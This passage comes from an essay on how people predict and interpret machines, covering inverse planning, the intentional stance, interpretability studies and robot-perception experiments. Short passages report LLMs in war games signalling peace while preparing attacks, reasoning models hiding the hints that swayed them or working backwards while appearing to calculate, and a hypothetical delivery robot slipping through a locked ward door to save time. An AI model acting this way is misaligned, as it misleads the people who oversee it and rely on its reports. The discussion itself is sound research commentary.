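Csibra thinks it unlikely that infants learned this from watching people and then extended it to balls, because nine-month-olds still attributed a goal to the ball when the researchers had removed every sign that it was alive or moving by itself. Looking times are only indirect evidence of what infants expect, but together the experiments suggest that people have a way of interpreting behaviour that they can apply to things quite unlike themselves. The experiments don't show whether a given machine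 is as efficient as people expect.

The experiments do not show that infants attribute beliefs, because an infant may only be relating the ball's movement to its goal and to the obstacles she can see herself. Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives only a goal, while "it wanted to be on the other side" describes the chicken's mind. They suggest that children start with explanations of the first kind and later treat goals as desires and obstacles as beliefs, which they have to do once they meet someone who acts on a false belief. An observer who never took this step would expect the robot to go round the glass wall, because the wall is there. She could redirect the robot only by putting something in its path, while someone who knows about its map could also change the map.

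*Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) argues that the rule that agents choose efficient means stays the same throughout development. Summarising earlier research, Liu and Spelke (2016) say that by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires to people by assuming that those people plan their actions to gain the most at the least cost.

### Working backwards from an action

So far the observer has mostly reasoned from beliefs and goals to an action. But with machines, she can often see what they do and has to work out what they believe or want. Inverse planning does this by asking which beliefs and goals would have made the action sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. It begins with a prediction of how an agent would probably act if it were pursuing a given goal, and then uses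 Bayes' rule to reason in the opposite direction:

P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The left side is the probability that the agent has a certain belief and goal, given what the observer has seen it do. This is proportional to the probability that an agent with that belief and goal would act this way, multiplied by how probable the belief and goal seemed beforehand (the prior). A common way to fill in the first of these is to assume that agents usually choose cheaper actions:

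P(action | belief, goal) ∝ exp(−b × cost)

The cost of an action is what an agent with that belief and goal would expect it to be. The number b measures how reliably the agent picks the lowest-cost option. If b is zero, it chooses at random, and if b is very large, it almost always picks the lowest-cost option. Even when a robot always takes the lowest-cost route, an observer needs to allow for some apparent deviation, because she knows its costs only roughly.

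Suppose the delivery robot can reach the post room by a short corridor at a cost of 4 or by a detour at a cost of 7. Builders sometimes block the corridor. If the robot has detected a blockage, it assigns the corridor a cost of 12, because it would have to turn back and take the detour. The observer thinks the robot is as likely to have detected a blockage as not, and she sets b at 0.5.

| | No blockage detected | Blockage detected |
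|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the corridor | 4 | 12 |
| Expected cost of the detour | 7 | 7 |
| Weight of the corridor, exp(−0.5 × cost) | 0.135 | 0.0025 |
| Weight of the detour, exp(−0.5 × cost) | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Probability of the detour | 0.18 | 0.92 |

The probability of the detour is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights in that column. If the observer then sees the robot take the detour, the probability that it has detected a blockage rises from 0.5 to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.18), or about 0.84. She has learned something about what the robot "believes" without looking at its map. She can also better predict the robot's next trip. Beforehand, she would have given the detour a 55 per cent chance, but if nothing changes, she should now give it about 80 per cent.

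How much she learns depends on her assumptions. If builders rarely work there and she had put the chance of a detected blockage at only 5 per cent, seeing the detour would raise it to 21 per cent. If she thought the robot chose its routes rather haphazardly, with b at 0.1, the same detour would raise her estimate only from 50 to 59 per cent. We learn little about an agent's mind from watching its actions if we don't expect it to be fairly rational.

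Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate. Suppose the robot might instead be taking the longer route to collect a second parcel from an office, and that this goal would make the detour as likely as a detected blockage would. If all three possibilities seemed equally likely at first, these two explanations each have a probability of about 45 per cent after the detour, and the observer can't tell whether the robot has new information or a new goal. In an example from Dennett, we can infer that a man standing under a tree thinks it is raining only if we assume that he wants to stay dry. Further observation can help, for instance if the robot stops at the office, but there are proofs that behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine an agent's goals.

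Baker and colleagues tested their model in a simple world of moving figures on a screen. The model could infer a figure's goal and predict what the figure would do in a new situation or when the obstacles changed. It reproduced the general pattern of several inferences that infants make and fitted adults' numerical predictions in a new experiment. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) compares several versions of the model with people's judgements in two further experiments, in which people inferred goals either during the action or afterwards. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents the approach as a general account of how people infer the mental states behind others' actions.

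This is good evidence that people can reason this way about agents that don't resemble them. However, the experiments compare the model with people's judgements, and people might agree with the model and still be wrong about a machine. A figure on a screen has few possible goals, and anyone can see the obstacles in its way. The penalties that shape a real machine's decisions may be much harder to guess.

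### When a machine's reasons are enough

Even if the intentional stance can predict machines, people subject to their decisions usually want to know whether those decisions are justified. Zerilli argues that an explanation that cites beliefs and goals is often enough for this too, as long as it also predicts what the machine does. He points out that we accept such explanations of human decisions, including official ones. If a council bans tall buildings, learning that its members wanted to preserve the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban would protect them is much more useful than seeing scans of their brains as they voted.

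His main example is a neural network that assigns risk scores to prisoners up for parole. It takes in 80 facts about each prisoner and passes them through three layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. Its "beliefs" include these facts and the generalisations it picked up in training, for instance that anyone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is a high risk. If this were all it had learned, we could easily predict that it would rate an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7 as a low risk. If it had learned to associate Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for picketing with high criminality, a prisoner could challenge his score without knowing anything about the network's layers.

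Another of his examples is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies. The wolves in its training pictures generally stood in snow and the huskies didn't, so it used the snow, as researchers discovered with LIME. Once we know that the network "believes" snow indicates a wolf, we can see that its reason is bad, and knowing its weights wouldn't help us judge that reason.

Zerilli argues that to know why an agent did something, we have to know that the factors we cite actually influenced what it did, and that we test this by seeing whether they would let us predict the same outcome again. He doesn't think accurate prediction is sufficient by itself, since someone could simulate a machine perfectly without knowing why it does anything.

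This test is weaker than Zerilli needs, because an explanation can predict well while citing the wrong factor, as in Peters's example of the reoffending program. Zerilli admits that an explanation would be somewhat misleading if it cited race when the network used only facts correlated with race, but he still calls it valuable if it predicts the scores. A better test is to change one fact at a time. If the explanation is right, two prisoners who differ only in race should get different scores. This test also doesn't require anyone to examine the network's inner workings, but it does require running the network on invented cases, which a prisoner usually can't do.

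Zerilli accepts that people need a deeper explanation when they want to repair or improve a system, or when the available reasons don't reliably predict its behaviour. He also thinks we should expect more detail from very simple systems, whose calculations hardly amount to a decision. Sometimes we know the reason and still can't judge it. One system found that asthma patients were more likely to recover from pneumonia, which looks absurd until one learns that doctors treat them more aggressively. Nobody has explained some other correlations, and in those cases it would be rash either to trust the system or to dismiss its findings.

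His defence covers supervised systems, which learn from examples that people have labelled. He assumes they are too simple to have ulterior motives, unlike a parole officer who wants to free a friend, so anyone who knows what they "believe" can safely expect them to act on it. We can't assume this of every machine now in use. The LLMs in Payne's war games sometimes signalled peace while preparing to attack, and anyone who relied on their stated reasons would have been badly wrong.

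Michels (2024), in seminar notes on Zerilli's paper, suggests that the intentional stance may work only for easy tasks with clear standards of success, and may not extend to a general AI cognitively superior to people. He also asks why a stance that belongs to human nature should help with things so different from us. Dennett's aliens are an answer to the second question, but they don't settle whether the stance still works when the agent is cleverer than its observer.

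### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

Critics may grant that the intentional stance predicts machines but deny that it lets us understand them. The caretaker, for example, could predict the robot's route but understood very little about it. Dennett agrees that prediction alone is not enough, and uses a story about Martians to show why. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested to him that beings of vastly superior intelligence might predict everything people do from physics alone, without treating them as having beliefs.

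Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a real and important pattern. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move on the telephone as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But they might not see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or that someone else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market.

He then imagines a contest in which a human and the Martian predict what will happen next. A woman answers the telephone and says that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour and that he should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside, carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's success would look like magic to anyone who knew nothing about beliefs and desires.

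This reply shows that the intentional stance does more than predict an outcome, because it also lets us identify which differences matter to that outcome. In the terms used earlier, it gives an explanation by reasons. It doesn't give a grasp of the steps, and Dennett never claimed that it did. His 1971 paper says that the intentional stance is empty as psychology because it takes rationality for granted and so can't explain it. He compares assuming that something inside a system can read signals or understand commands to taking out a loan, which the theorist must eventually repay by finding a mechanism that can do this. He adds that successful predictions from the intentional stance don't confirm any particular picture of how the system works.

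An explanation by reasons may not tell us much about a very simple machine. The device in a thermostat could, if connected differently, control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it has much to do with heat, even though we might say that it believes the room is too cold and wants to make it warmer. Dennett imagines improving it gradually. Its makers give it eyes to see people shivering and ears to hear them complain. They teach it geography, so that it can infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and let it buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and it becomes harder to interpret its states as being about anything but the temperature of that room. On this view, we have firmer grounds for ascribing beliefs to versatile machines than to simple ones, even though the workings of versatile machines are harder to follow.

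### Predicting a stronger player

A harder problem for the intentional stance is that observers have to work out the best action themselves. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent can confidently predict that she will lose, but not which moves will beat her. If she could always work out what the opponent would play, she could play those moves herself and be just as strong. Dennett wrote in 1971 that his prediction of a chess computer's move might fail if he wasn't as good as the computer at finding the best one. At the time, he could still recommend the intentional stance as a person's best hope of beating such a computer, but programs have since become far stronger than any human player.

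One reply is that the intentional stance narrows the possibilities even when it doesn't pick out a single move. Dennett says that a typical chess position offers very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. If there are 30 legal moves, a guess among all of them has about a 3 per cent chance of being right, while a guess among the best six has about a 17 per cent chance. But this assumes that the observer can tell which six are best. A stronger player may be stronger because he finds good moves that she would reject as blunders, so her shortlist is likely to leave out the moves she most needs help predicting.

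Dennett also replies that we rarely need such fine detail. Nobody can predict every purchase a stock trader will make or every word of a politician's speech, but we may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today or that the politician will side with the unions. He imagines a US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Although nothing like this has ever happened, we can predict that the president would meet the cabinet, the secretary would lose his duties, and newspapers would print editorials about it. Similarly, someone deciding whether to bet against a chess program only needs to predict whether it will win.

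A spectator can also use a strong chess program to calculate the best move, and she will then predict another program's moves much better than she could by herself. But she has to trust a second machine whose reasoning she can't follow, though she can check how well it has predicted the moves so far.

Superior planning also makes it harder to infer a machine's beliefs from its actions. Suppose the delivery robot has found a way through a storeroom that the observer doesn't know about, which reduces the cost of the detour from 7 to 3. It will probably take the detour whether or not anything blocks the corridor. After seeing the detour, she still puts the chance that the robot has detected a blockage at 84 per cent, but she would put it at about 61 per cent if she knew about the storeroom. Her arithmetic is correct and the robot is behaving rationally, but she is too confident because it knows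 a better plan than she does.

Whether this matters depends on what the observer needs to know. Someone who only wants her parcels can rely on a more capable robot to deliver them without knowing how. A hospital inspector does need to know how, because a robot scored only on time and battery use might learn to follow nurses through a locked ward door if that saved ten seconds. The inspector could predict that the robot would find some quick way to deliver the parcels and still not think of that one.

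## The argument that the machine itself must be examined

A program can give the right answer for a reason that nobody would guess, and a long record of right answers won't reveal it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that was very good at recognising horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the standard photograph collection it had learned from carried a small tag naming their source, and the classifier was relying on that tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

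The researchers also studied a deep neural network that scored very well on the same collection. It relied on the horse and its rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. Anyone who had seen only the two programs' test scores would have expected both to work on a farm, where photographs have no tags. For people who hold the third position, cases like this show that predicting a machine's behavior from the outside is not enough. They think we can and must examine how a machine reaches its answers.

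The researchers found the tag by making heatmaps. Their method works backwards through the classifier's calculation, dividing the final score among all the pixels so that their shares add up to that score. If a picture scores 10 for "horse" and 8 of those points fall on the animal, the classifier is probably doing what its makers wanted. In the tagged pictures, the points were concentrated in the lower left corner.

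Someone who prefers the intentional stance can describe this case too, by saying the classifier "believes" that the tag indicates a horse, just as Zerilli's wolf detector "believes" that snow indicates a wolf. Cutting out the tag and pasting it elsewhere were also tests of outward behaviour, but the researchers knew what to test because they had seen the heatmaps. People hardly ever look through all 9,963 pictures in the collection, and an observer who expects a horse detector to respond to horses has no reason to think of a tag.

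### Locate, intervene, check

A heatmap shows which parts of an input mattered, but not how the machine used them. Interpretability research also studies what happens between input and output. Each unit in a network produces a number, its activation, and researchers try to find out what particular patterns of activations represent.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and tried to find out whether it kept track of the board. They recorded its activations during many games and trained a much simpler program, known as a probe, to tell from the activations alone whether, say, square e4 held a black tile. The probe could do this, so the information was somewhere in the network.

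A network can contain information that it never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations until they matched the pattern for a white tile on e4. The network then chose moves that suited a board with a white tile there. This is like editing the delivery robot's map and watching it take another route, except that the researchers had to find the map first.

A pattern can pass this kind of test and still differ from a human belief. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues found the part of an LLM that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They edited this part so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change went beyond a single word. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". An observer who says that this model believes the tower is in Rome will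 predict some of its answers correctly and get others wrong, and she can't know which without further tests.

### A sum worked one way and described another

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small LLM made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found that it runs two calculations in parallel. One roughly estimates the sum. The other works out the exact last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both results.

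When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Both accounts predict the answer 95, so a correct answer can't show which is true, but a mistake might. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, whereas a rough estimate that is too high could give 105, with the last digit still right.

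Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic separately, by whatever method training produced. Its explanation could therefore be wrong without being an attempt to deceive. People may be in a similar position. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) note that cognitive scientists disagree about how far people can observe their own thinking. Some think we report our reasons because we were conscious of them when we decided. Others think we infer plausible reasons from what we did, as the participants in the choice-blindness experiments seem to have done.

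A model's later explanation of its answer is therefore weak evidence of how it reached that answer. The reasoning that many LLMs now write before they answer might be better evidence, because the model then uses it. Chalmers hopes this reasoning could sometimes work as a record of the model's thoughts, but warns that it is often unfaithful (it misdescribes what went on inside the model) and probably very incomplete. He cites work from 2023 in which models often gave false reasons for their answers.

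Later models still gave incomplete accounts of their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had changed its answer to the one in the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar by examining a model's internal workings. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a difficult calculation along with a suggested answer, and it worked backwards from that answer to find a step that would produce it, while writing as though it were calculating forwards.

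So if a model's reasoning mentions an influence, the influence was probably real, but we can't conclude much if the reasoning mentions none. Suppose a model mentions a quarter of the hints that sway it and never mentions one that doesn't. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a hint swayed the model, and finds no mention of the hint in the reasoning, the chance falls only to 43 per cent.

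### What a model is ready to put into words

A model may be able to report some of its internal processing more easily than the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from a theory of the human brain. According to that theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic and hidden from us, but we can report, hold in mind and reason with a small part of it.

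The researchers looked for a counterpart in Claude with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures the average effect of a pattern of activations on the model's eventual output across many contexts. If strengthening a pattern tends to make the word "France" more likely later on, the researchers treat it as something the model is ready to express as "France". They call the set of these patterns the J-space.

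The lens selects patterns that tend to end up in words, so unsurprisingly, the model can report them. More interestingly, the model also uses them. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says that once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally, speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, but it lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions.

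This might eventually help us decide when to trust a model's account of itself. A report about something in the J-space could describe a thought the model used, while a report about something outside it is more likely to be made up, as with the sum. It is too early to rely heavily on this, since Anthropic was studying its own model, though outsiders had some influence on the work. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed it with Jack Lindsey while it was in progress, and the researchers revised it partly in response to their questions.

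### Reading beliefs and goals off the inside

Even with a complete list of the concepts active in a model, we couldn't predict what it will do. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, which might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know what attitude the system takes to the whole thought. A lending program that believes a certain group is often denied loans is very different from one that has this as its goal.

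He therefore proposes "thought logging", in which a second system reads a machine's internal states and lists its beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence over time. In his simplest example, a chess program's log would record that the program has the goal of winning, is 80 per cent confident it will win if it moves its queen to f8, adopts the goal of making this move, and then makes it. A fuller log would also show which earlier thoughts led to each later one.

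Dennett also wanted to find out what agents believe and want, but he relied on their behaviour. Chalmers starts from an alternative that the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1974. Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man named Karl and had to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meaning of his words. Nobody has that much information about a person's brain, but engineers can record nearly everything a network computes.

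An observer could use a machine's log to answer questions that its behaviour leaves open. When the delivery robot took the detour, she couldn't tell whether it had detected a blockage or was going to collect a second parcel. She could find out by reading its map and its list of errands. But the robot's engineers chose the form in which it stores these, which isn't true of the information in a trained network.

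To interpret a network, Chalmers draws on two ideas from philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its meaning. The first is that a state is about cats if it reliably occurs when cats are around. The second is that it is about cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats, such as looking for them. Researchers rely on the first idea when they train a probe and on the second when they intervene on the network. Chalmers thinks neither will be enough alone. The first idea works well for things a system perceives but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the second is limited because behaviour often fits more than one interpretation.

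Existing methods are a long way from producing such a log. To train a probe, researchers must already know which statements are true, which is easy for a board game but hard for most of the world. Such a probe also finds only things that work like beliefs, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend it to goals without some other information about what the goals are. This is a serious gap, because people who worry about powerful machines mostly want to know about their goals. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

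He doesn't claim that a log would replace other ways of predicting machines. A full account of the computation will often give better predictions than a list of beliefs and goals, but it would leave out the machine's reasons, just as the Martians' calculations in Dennett's story leave out people's reasons.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Examining a machine might also help with the problem of the stronger player, whose best moves an observer can't work out herself. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts inside it, although it had never seen a human game (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through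 concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers compared the network's activations along the chosen continuation with those along weaker ones, and looked for a direction v in the activations that satisfied

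v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen continuation and z⁻ for those along a weaker one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, so the chosen continuation must always contain at least as much of v as the weaker one. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also favoured a v that involved few units, so that it would stand for one idea and not a jumble.

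To find which of these candidate concepts were useful to others, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in the relevant positions, and trained it on examples of each concept. They kept a concept only if the training helped in new positions, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Training on the examples also helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers then discarded 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games accounted for them too well.

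Four grandmasters took part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied the continuations AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

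| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One puzzle shows why AlphaZero's moves are hard to predict. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance made this seemingly wasteful detour worthwhile because it weakened the protection around Black's king. White could then sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead, but without the pawn move the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand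 and two of four new ones afterwards.

Another concept prioritized space and active pieces over material. In the earlier version, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles on this concept. In a later puzzle, he or she rejected the right move because Black could try to hold on to extra material, a possibility to which AlphaZero gave less weight.

This is encouraging, but the study was very small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. They think the second possibility is less likely with such experienced players. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, which the researchers had selected using AlphaZero's activations. We don't know whether they would have learned as much from a random selection of AlphaZero's games, because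 the researchers tested this only on the program they had trained.

### Objections to looking inside

The most obvious objection is that researchers understand so little of any large model that an inspector may miss the part that will cause an accident. Chalmers describes a 2024 study that broke down the activations in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet into 34 million features, of which only about 100 are active at once. Claude itself interpreted the features, and just under half seemed to have a meaning that people could recognise. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's researchers say that they don't understand how models do most of the things they do.

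Some questions can be answered without understanding the whole machine, though. The researchers didn't have to understand everything about the horse classifier to show that it relied on the tag. But a partial understanding can't show that nothing else is wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heatmaps from the deep network that had recognised horses properly, and saw no problem. They then used a program to sort the heatmaps into groups, and found that the network was recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that software had added to make the pictures square.

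Researchers can sometimes understand a small network completely. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained one to add six-digit numbers and worked out how it did so. They then copied this network into a larger one, which reused its parts for both addition and subtraction. Engineers might build bigger systems out of parts they understand, but a network that only does arithmetic is much simpler than an LLM.

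Another worry is that researchers find human concepts because those are what they look for. A probe for black tiles can only detect black tiles. The labels researchers give to features can also mislead. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labelled "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters people, but Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The label describes what the model is doing and may have nothing to do with how the model represents the situation.

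Interventions provide some protection, since a badly chosen label should lead researchers to mispredict what happens when they change the feature. The AlphaZero researchers went further and searched for concepts without naming them first. They found the results hard to describe and warned that any label would oversimplify. This limits explanation, but the grandmasters learned from examples and seem to have managed without names.

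Ordinary people may not benefit from any of this. Chalmers distinguishes explanations for researchers from explanations for the people a system's decisions affect, and his proposal is mainly about the first kind. A woman whose bank has refused her a loan can't do anything with a list of activations, and the bank probably wouldn't let her see it. But patients rely on medicines that only chemists can analyse, and specialists could similarly examine the lending program and tell her in ordinary language that it had counted her brother's missed payments against her.

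Translating the findings has its own risks, because people fill in what an explanation leaves out. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so it drove too fast, hit a bump and lost control. Someone who hears only that the car was speeding may conclude that its makers taught it to ignore speed limits, when it was obeying the limit it had read. Jacovi and colleagues suggest letting people ask about other cases, such as whether the car would have crashed with a clean camera.

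They also doubt that an explanation can be both completely faithful to a machine and readable. In their view, an explanation succeeds if the understanding it gives people matches whatever they later see the machine do. The school method would probably pass this test as an account of how Claude adds, because it fits every sum that Claude gets right. That account may be enough for someone checking a restaurant bill, but an engineer who wants to know which sums Claude will get wrong needs to know about the rough estimate.

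## Different sensors: can people work out what a machine knows?

Anyone who takes the intentional stance has to know what information the machine has, but this can be hard to find out. The onlooker in the atrium, for example, couldn't see that the robot's map omitted the glass wall.

Thellman and Ziemke (2021) named this difficulty in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*. A perceptual belief is what an agent takes to be true because of what its senses or sensors have registered, such as the robot's "belief" that the atrium is open. People share their surroundings with robots but often can't judge what a robot knows about those surroundings, because few of them understand how it perceives. This makes it hard to predict a robot or talk to it about objects. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario from their earlier research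 in which someone asks a robot that is tidying a table to pass a cup at the far end, outside the robot's view. Participants assumed that the robot could see the cup, expected to get it, and wanted an explanation when they didn't.

An onlooker who knows that lidar can miss the glass wall also needs some idea of what the robot's software does with a weak return. The software might mark the square as free, or treat it as doubtful and slow the robot down.

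A machine can also register something without recognising what it is. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi drove on with a pedestrian beneath it while trying to pull over. The Autopian, a car website, quotes a report on the accident which found that the car's lidar had the pedestrian's raised leg in view just before the impact. The car later stopped sooner than programmed because one wheel, which was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, was turning at a different speed from the others and set off a diagnostic check. A bystander who knew what each sensor could pick up might still have expected the car to recognise that someone was under it.

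It seems to help if an observer separates what an agent can perceive from how it decides. In *Understanding and Imitating Human-Robot Motion with Restricted Visual Fields*, Bhatt, Zhen and colleagues (2024) had people steer through a cluttered scene with a limited field of view. A program predicted their behaviour better when it modelled these limits separately from their way of moving. Here a machine was predicting people, but a person predicting a machine faces the same two questions.

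### A ball behind a curtain

*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) reports four experiments, with 155 participants in total, that adapted the false-belief task to a robot. Participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, with two baskets in front of it and a ball in one of them. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other basket. When asked where the ball was, the robot pointed with one arm.

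Instead of asking participants for a prediction, the researchers used an eye tracker to record which arm each one glanced at before the robot moved. Someone who glanced at the arm next to the original basket apparently thought the robot didn't know the ball had been moved, and someone who glanced at the other arm apparently thought it did. In a practice round, 20 of the 22 people who glanced at either arm looked at the correct one, so participants expected the robot to see the ball and answer sensibly.

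Thirty participants saw a blackout curtain. Thirteen of them glanced at an arm in time, and 11 of those glances implied that the robot couldn't see through the cloth. If people glanced at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Another 30 participants saw a transparent shower curtain. Ten of them gave a usable glance, and 4 of those glances implied that the robot couldn't see the ball move, which is close to what guessing would produce.

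The third group of 30 also saw the blackout curtain, but the containers made distinctive noises when the experimenter opened them and dropped the ball in. A person behind the curtain would have known from the sounds where the ball had gone. All eight usable glances went to the same arm, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that all eight participants assumed the robot had heard the move. However, they report that the glances went to the left arm, next to the original basket, which in this experiment would mean that participants thought the robot had not heard. Either the word "left" or the conclusion must be a mistake.

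Thellman and Ziemke think that most participants credited the robot with senses like their own. That would fit the egocentric errors that simulation tends to produce, but the evidence is mixed. People who used themselves as the model should have expected the robot to see through the shower curtain, and only 6 of 10 did. The blackout curtain result fits better, but someone who knows that ordinary cameras can't see through cloth would make the same prediction without thinking about human eyes. The noisy containers are the best test, because working out where a ball is from the sound of a lid is a fairly advanced human skill, but that result is the one with the discrepancy.

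The experiments better support the more modest conclusion that people meeting a robot for the first time can't tell what it can perceive by looking at it, so they will often be wrong if its senses are unusual. If this robot had been able to see through cloth, 11 of 13 predictions would have been wrong.

### Learning by watching and by being told

Thellman and Ziemke then let the first two groups watch the robot's answers over five rounds. They had arranged these to defy expectations. The robot behind the blackout curtain always pointed to the right basket, as if it could see through cloth, and the robot behind the transparent curtain always got it wrong. The share of correct predictions changed as follows:

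| Round | Usable predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 22 | 64% |
| 3 | 26 | 73% |
| 4 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 26 | 69% |

The starting figure was low partly because of the choice of robots, since anyone in either group who expected human-like sight was bound to be wrong. More importantly, people adjusted quickly, with most of the improvement coming after they had seen the robot answer once. About three predictions in ten were still wrong at the end, and five rounds are too few to show whether more practice would have helped.

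It is less clear what the participants had learned. They might have worked out that the robot could see through cloth, which is inverse planning applied to its senses. But they might only have noticed that this robot always points to the ball, or that it never does. Either rule would give the right answer in every later round. The difference would matter if someone replaced the curtain with a wooden board or put the robot in another room, but the experiment didn't test either change. Similarly, the caretaker who has watched the delivery robot hit the glass wall can predict that it will hit that wall again, but he might not expect trouble from a mirror in the lift unless he understands why the wall was a problem.

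Telling people about a robot's senses looks like a quicker way to give them this kind of understanding. The survey *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (2023) warns that people may assume a robot can see everything around it, and recommends explaining the robot's strengths and limitations to its users. In their last experiment, Thellman and Ziemke showed 65 new participants all three situations. Before each one, about half read an on-screen message about the robot's senses, for instance that it could see through things people can't.

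The people who read the messages predicted correctly 63 per cent of the time (24 of 38), compared with 44 per cent (16 of 36) for those who didn't. This difference isn't statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may be of limited value. That is too pessimistic, because with so few predictions, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 41. The messages may have helped a great deal. They did make a significant difference with the blackout curtain, where they raised correct predictions by 42 points. The later messages may also have confused people, because they described a robot that looked the same but had different abilities each time. An employee who only has to learn once that the delivery robot can't detect glass has an easier task.

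The small number of usable predictions weakens all four experiments. On average, only 38 per cent of participants glanced at an arm in time. The test with the transparent curtain had 10 usable glances and would have needed at least 30 to reveal a small or medium tendency. The participants, who were mostly in their twenties, watched videos and never met the robot. Pepper had no working vision in the videos, so "correct" meant matching a script the researchers had written.

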